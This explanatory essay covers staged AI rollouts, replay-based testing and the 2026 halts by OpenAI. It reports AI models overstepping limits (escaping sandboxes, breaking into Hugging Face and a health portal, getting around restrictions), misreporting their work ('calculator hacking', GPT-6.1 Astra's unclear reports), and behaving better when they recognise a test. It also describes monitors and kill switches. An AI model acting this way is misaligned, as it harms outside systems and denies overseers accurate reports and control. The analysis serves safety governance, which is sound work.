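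Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live service. Anthropic's staff missed faults in Claude Code for much the same reason. When Williams's team replayed conversations to check an earlier release, GPT-5.1, their automated audit found calculator hacking, which was then new.

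OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Even psychosis and mania, which come up in 0.01% of messages, would appear in only about 30 of 300,000 randomly replayed messages. An operator that wants to know how a new model treats people in crisis should deliberately replay many more of those messages, then weight the results.

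Replay also doesn't reveal slow harm. The new model writes only one answer, to a user whose earlier messages responded to the old model. If the new model is slightly more flattering each time, replay doesn't show how 50 such answers would change the user. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with several turns, but they were forecasting the model's behaviour, and slow harm also depends on the user's.

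The researchers also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a mode that people may choose for their most sensitive questions.

AI agents are also difficult to test because they can edit files or send requests to other systems, and letting an unreleased model do this for real could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the responses of those systems, using records of real ones. When an AI judge was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

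Outsiders can use public chat data as a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were usually within about a factor of three of the real rates, but they were much worse for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents. WildChat is also unlikely to reveal harms that develop over long conversations, because about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages.

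### Uses that people discover after release

People keep finding new uses for a chatbot, whereas ordinary software has a fairly fixed set of functions. According to TRT Haber's *Araştırma*, a survey in early 2025 found that 13% of young Americans had asked chatbots for psychological advice, and a similar survey that November found 19%. If such advice harmed a constant share of the people who sought it, the number harmed would have risen by almost half without any change to the software.

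The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei describes people who start using a chatbot for everyday tasks and gradually begin to discuss their lives with it, a process she calls "relational drift" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). A first stage may end before this happens to someone who joined it to get help with spreadsheets.

A new model can also change what people ask for. OpenAI names this as a limit of replay, since old conversations can't contain requests that only make sense with a new ability. Replaying the most recent conversations helps with gradual changes in requests, but not with sudden ones, such as those caused by a new tool.

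An operator can respond by tracking what people use the model for and treating rapid growth in a risky use as a new rollout. If the number of people seeking mental-health advice doubles, for example, the operator can learn little about the new users from the earlier tests, and it could limit that use while it collects new data.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a new version of Word, an AI model might behave better in a trial if something about a prompt suggests that it comes from a test. The results would then be unrepresentative even if the prompts covered every situation that real users bring.

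When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost 100% of those from traditional tests, many of which use invented material. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. But Williams and colleagues also found that models reasoned about how they might be judged far more often in traditional tests than in real use.

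A clean test result can be worthless if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A harmful model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, and detects nearly all of them, is about as likely to pass as a sound model. Tests are harder to recognize when the requests are real, as they are in a first stage with real users and in replayed conversations. An operator can therefore use replay to check its other tests. If a model misbehaves more in replayed conversations than in invented ones on the same subjects, the operator should pause the release until it knows why.

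## Deciding to halt the most capable models

A small first stage limits how many users a fault can harm, but a highly capable model can do damage before it has any users. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since had to decide, usually with very little evidence, when to halt training and testing as well as releases.

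| What OpenAI halted in 2026 | Evidence | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a long-running model, some weeks before 20 July | Several unwanted actions during limited staff use | New tests, more training, and monitoring of whole sessions |
| Some training of its latest models, for two weeks (announced on 18 August) | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a new model might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment requirements |
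| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | One agent in one training run reached an outside service | A repair, more security testing, and no live internet access in training |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Worse results than the previous model in two safety evaluations | OpenAI still listed it in November as a model it had held back |

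### The pauses in staff use and training

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first of these halts, which came from ordinary work with a model that could spend hours or days on one problem. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed this behaviour. Staff found it because a limited group was using the model under monitoring.

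OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, since a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even if each step looks acceptable. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. This check was useful, but it is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new failures, because engineers had designed them with the replayed failures in mind.

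OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have safeguards against that harm even while it is developing such a model, whereas for the lower "High" level it needs them only before release.

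Astra had harmed nobody and had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI acted because it could not "rule out" that the model was at the Critical level, it told Axios on 7 August (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Waiting for proof would have meant further training a possibly dangerous model in research systems like those that other models had just escaped. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, so the alarm was not false.

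The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. By then it had isolated risky jobs more strictly and extended its monitoring. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI also had evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. If there were 100 runs, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%. The test also covered only a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about.

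### Why one incident was enough in September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents, but the company stopped the run within hours. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a wider pause later that week.

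The reason was OpenAI's safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An operator needs only one occurrence to show that a model can do something that had been assumed impossible, whereas showing that a car crashes too often takes many miles of driving.

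Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that when OpenAI looked further, it found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way, and that monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. Sometimes monitoring had treated an agent's failure to retrieve the information it was searching for as a sign that the agent had not got out. In a separate case, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June, and OpenAI did not discover this until 11 August.

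By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The few incidents the company knew about when it made its decisions were therefore a poor guide to the total number, and weeks without an alert had been weak evidence that the controls worked.

OpenAI would resume training only after it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. For the tests, it set AI agents to attack its own training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI then cut training off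 from the live internet and gave its models a stored copy of web pages instead.

This was better evidence for resuming than OpenAI had in August, when it restarted with new controls and one of them failed within a month. But two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also reported finding several new weaknesses in October. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify restoring internet access.

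### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent, but it also acted outside its authority more often. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less "lazy" than its predecessor but did not meet OpenAI's standard for telling users clearly what work it had done. No escape by the model has been publicly reported.

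Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than the previous one in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. That alone proves little, because some scores will fall by chance if a company runs enough evaluations. The size of the drop and what the evaluation measures matter more.

The evaluations seem to have measured the right things here. A model that exceeds its authority does more damage if it is also more persistent. A model that misreports its actions also undermines a staged rollout, because the operator and the first users rely partly on those reports to know whether anything has gone wrong. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to 1% of users and watching for complaints would have been a poor way to settle the question.

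A false alarm would also have done little harm. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so users temporarily lost only its improvement over the previous version.

### The stages before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next.

- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. It does not yet know how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.
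- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure.
- **External deployment.** Customers get the model. By this point OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the product.

Giving the model to a few hundred employees may be enough to expose OpenAI to serious harm, because the model can reach systems that ordinary customers cannot. Risk therefore doesn't simply grow with the number of users, as it does in Microsoft's rollouts of Office, and OpenAI has to justify the second stage about as carefully as the third.

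OpenAI divides the power to halt a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (2024) that the committee can delay a launch.

The people at OpenAI who weigh the evidence most closely can only advise, and leadership can overrule them at a time when the company is preparing for a stock-market listing. Several of them have also left. Axios lists Sandhini Agarwal among the recent departures, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that she chaired the advisory group in 2025. In November OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, but the company still decides whether to halt. ITPro's *OpenAI pens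 AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' job as assessing and reporting.

### Stopping a single job

A committee is too slow to handle an alarm in the middle of a training run. OpenAI has had a rule for such cases since August. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

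This makes halting the default. If "conclusively" means 99% sure, the teams halt whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1%. Halting at those odds is right if a missed breach is at least 99 times as bad as a needless pause, which is plausible when the pause only wastes some computing time.

In September the halt took much longer. Monitoring flagged the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI missed its own deadline by two hours.

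*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI has since built. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone cancels that permission, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access. Researchers must also link each job that uses agents to an approved safety case.

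The 35 seconds cover only the last step. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour before anyone cancels its permission. The long-running model that OpenAI's staff tested in 2026 once took about that long to get around a restriction.

Monitoring also depends partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that this reasoning does not always show a model's motives accurately.

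False alarms may be the larger practical problem. Suppose OpenAI runs 100,000 jobs a week, and ten of them cross a security boundary. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Staff may start to ignore such a monitor, as Meta's engineers did with noisy checks. OpenAI has not published how often it halts jobs or how many of those halts were mistaken, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

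### Staff and vetted partners as first users

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the first release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber skills, to selected organisations. Most of them built or maintained widely used software, and Anthropic wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The model ran as a hosted service, so Anthropic could watch for misuse and withdraw access.

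In June, Anthropic released what Axios calls a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. The first partners had used a different version, so their experience could only partly justify the wider release. The rest of the justification had to come from tests of the added safeguards.

OpenAI instead released Astra broadly but kept its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It planned to extend access to those features later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work.

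A trial with vetted partners can show how capable a model is, because the partners can recognize a serious security flaw. It can also show how often safeguards block legitimate work. But it gives an operator almost no evidence about misuse. If one person in 10,000 would use the model for an attack, 1,000 unvetted users would include 0.1 such people on average, and vetting is meant to exclude them. The operator should therefore expect to see no misuse in a partner trial, whether or not the safeguards work.

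People hired to attack the safeguards are a better substitute for criminals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its rules, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the model's refusals, so the real figure could be much lower. Even so, the decision to widen the rollout should depend on how well the whole system withstands repeated attempts.

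Employees are better test users when the danger comes from the model itself. Like the partners, they don't want to attack anyone, but they give models long, difficult research tasks that few customers attempt. These unusual tasks bring out the model's worst behavior early, though they also make the staff's failure rate a misleading forecast for the public.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI offers its main models as services and controls who can use them, so it can withdraw one in about a day, as it did with the flattering GPT-4o update. But someone who has used a model to find a security flaw still knows about it after the model is withdrawn.

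If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run a copy, so the developer cannot roll back the release. Altman gave this as his reason for delaying an open-weight model in July 2025, according to Analytics Insight.

A developer should halt at a lower probability of harm if it can't withdraw the model later. Suppose the full harm from a dangerous model would be 40 times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe one. Published weights can't be recalled, so the developer should withhold them if the probability of serious harm is above 1/41, or about 2.4%. If the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it after a tenth of the harm has happened, the harm is four times as bad as needlessly withholding the model, and the threshold rises to 20%. A developer that puts the probability at 5% should therefore release the hosted model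 but not publish the weights.

Hosting a model first therefore makes sense if the developer uses the time to learn something. The Chinese company Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, after which it could no longer halt the release. Twelve days is long enough to find common faults but far too short to find harms that develop slowly. The developer also cannot learn from hosted use what people will do once they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

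OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, much more slowly because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had also worked with outside researchers who studied how convincing the text was and how extremists might use the model.

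The lack of observed misuse was the weakest part of this case. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see them, and convincing fake text is hard to detect. If there were a 5% chance that the model was harmful, and a harmful model had only a 20% chance of producing visible misuse within nine months, seeing none in that time would lower the 5% to about 4%. Earlier stages also involved smaller models, which might have been too weak to be worth misusing.

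GPT-2 seems to have done little harm. The slow release was still useful because it gave researchers months to study smaller versions before the full one became public and could not be recalled. But by August 2019, two other researchers had published their own copy of the full-sized model, so OpenAI no longer had much to withhold.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed, a technology site. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

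Most incidents in the Act's definition involve death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An event like the one on 20 September, which led OpenAI to stop training its best models but injured nobody, may well fall outside the definition.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadline for a first report at two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

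Neither law sets a probability of harm, number of incidents or test score at which a developer must halt. Developers choose their own limits. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws and defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely.

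The companies' own policies also leave much to judgment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine developers had set capability thresholds, but only xAI and Magic put heavy emphasis on numerical benchmarks. Vague thresholds have one advantage, since the wording "cannot rule out" allowed OpenAI to act in August before it had a decisive result. But they also make it possible for a company that wants to continue to decide that it can rule out the danger.

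In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit like this can punish a company for halting too late, but only after the damage has happened.

### Whether to halt on weak evidence

Halting has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, and it says the stricter security has caused great expense and delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that customers will wait longer for new models. Some of them would use those models to protect people. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

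A company that halts alone may also let less careful rivals take the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. It argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

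The argument depends on how many users would move and where they would go. Suppose a halt sends a share s of a model's users to a rival whose model is R times as likely to harm them. The halt reduces total harm only if s × R is less than 1. With a rival three times as dangerous, total harm rises by 50% if half the users switch and falls by 70% if a tenth do.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 gave users little reason to leave, because customers did not yet have the affected models. The same goes for GPT-6.1 Astra. The argument that halting a model helps rivals is stronger when a company withdraws a popular product, and it also applies when a pause lasts long enough for competitors to overtake the company.

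InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that, before OpenAI took its models offline, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler questioned whether the safety gain would justify the burden on a company acting alone, since researchers might have to move into the data centres. The stored copy of the web avoids much of that burden and protects outsiders such as Hugging Face whatever OpenAI's rivals do.

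OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading for stock-market listings, which adds to the commercial pressure to continue, but companies can also have commercial reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without the August pause.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky accepts that premature standards could obstruct progress, but thinks that waiting for mature research could take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. OpenAI has done this, adding requirements after each incident. But this flexibility also lets companies drop a commitment, as Anthropic did in February.

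The case for halting on weak evidence is strongest when the halt is short and easy to reverse but the possible harm is long-lasting and hard to reverse. OpenAI's August and September pauses fit that description. Each lasted about two weeks or less and gave engineers time to look for faults they did not know about, and they found many. Even if they had found none, the company would have lost only some research time and could have continued with better evidence.

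A pause of many months would be harder to defend on the same evidence. The most useful tests may be finished in the first few weeks, while the losses from delay grow every week and rivals may catch up. Developers would need to act together to pause for that long. Altman has discussed a coordinated pause with rival companies, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement may be difficult. OpenAI has also called for international standards that would cover open-weight models, according to *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* (Business Today). But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
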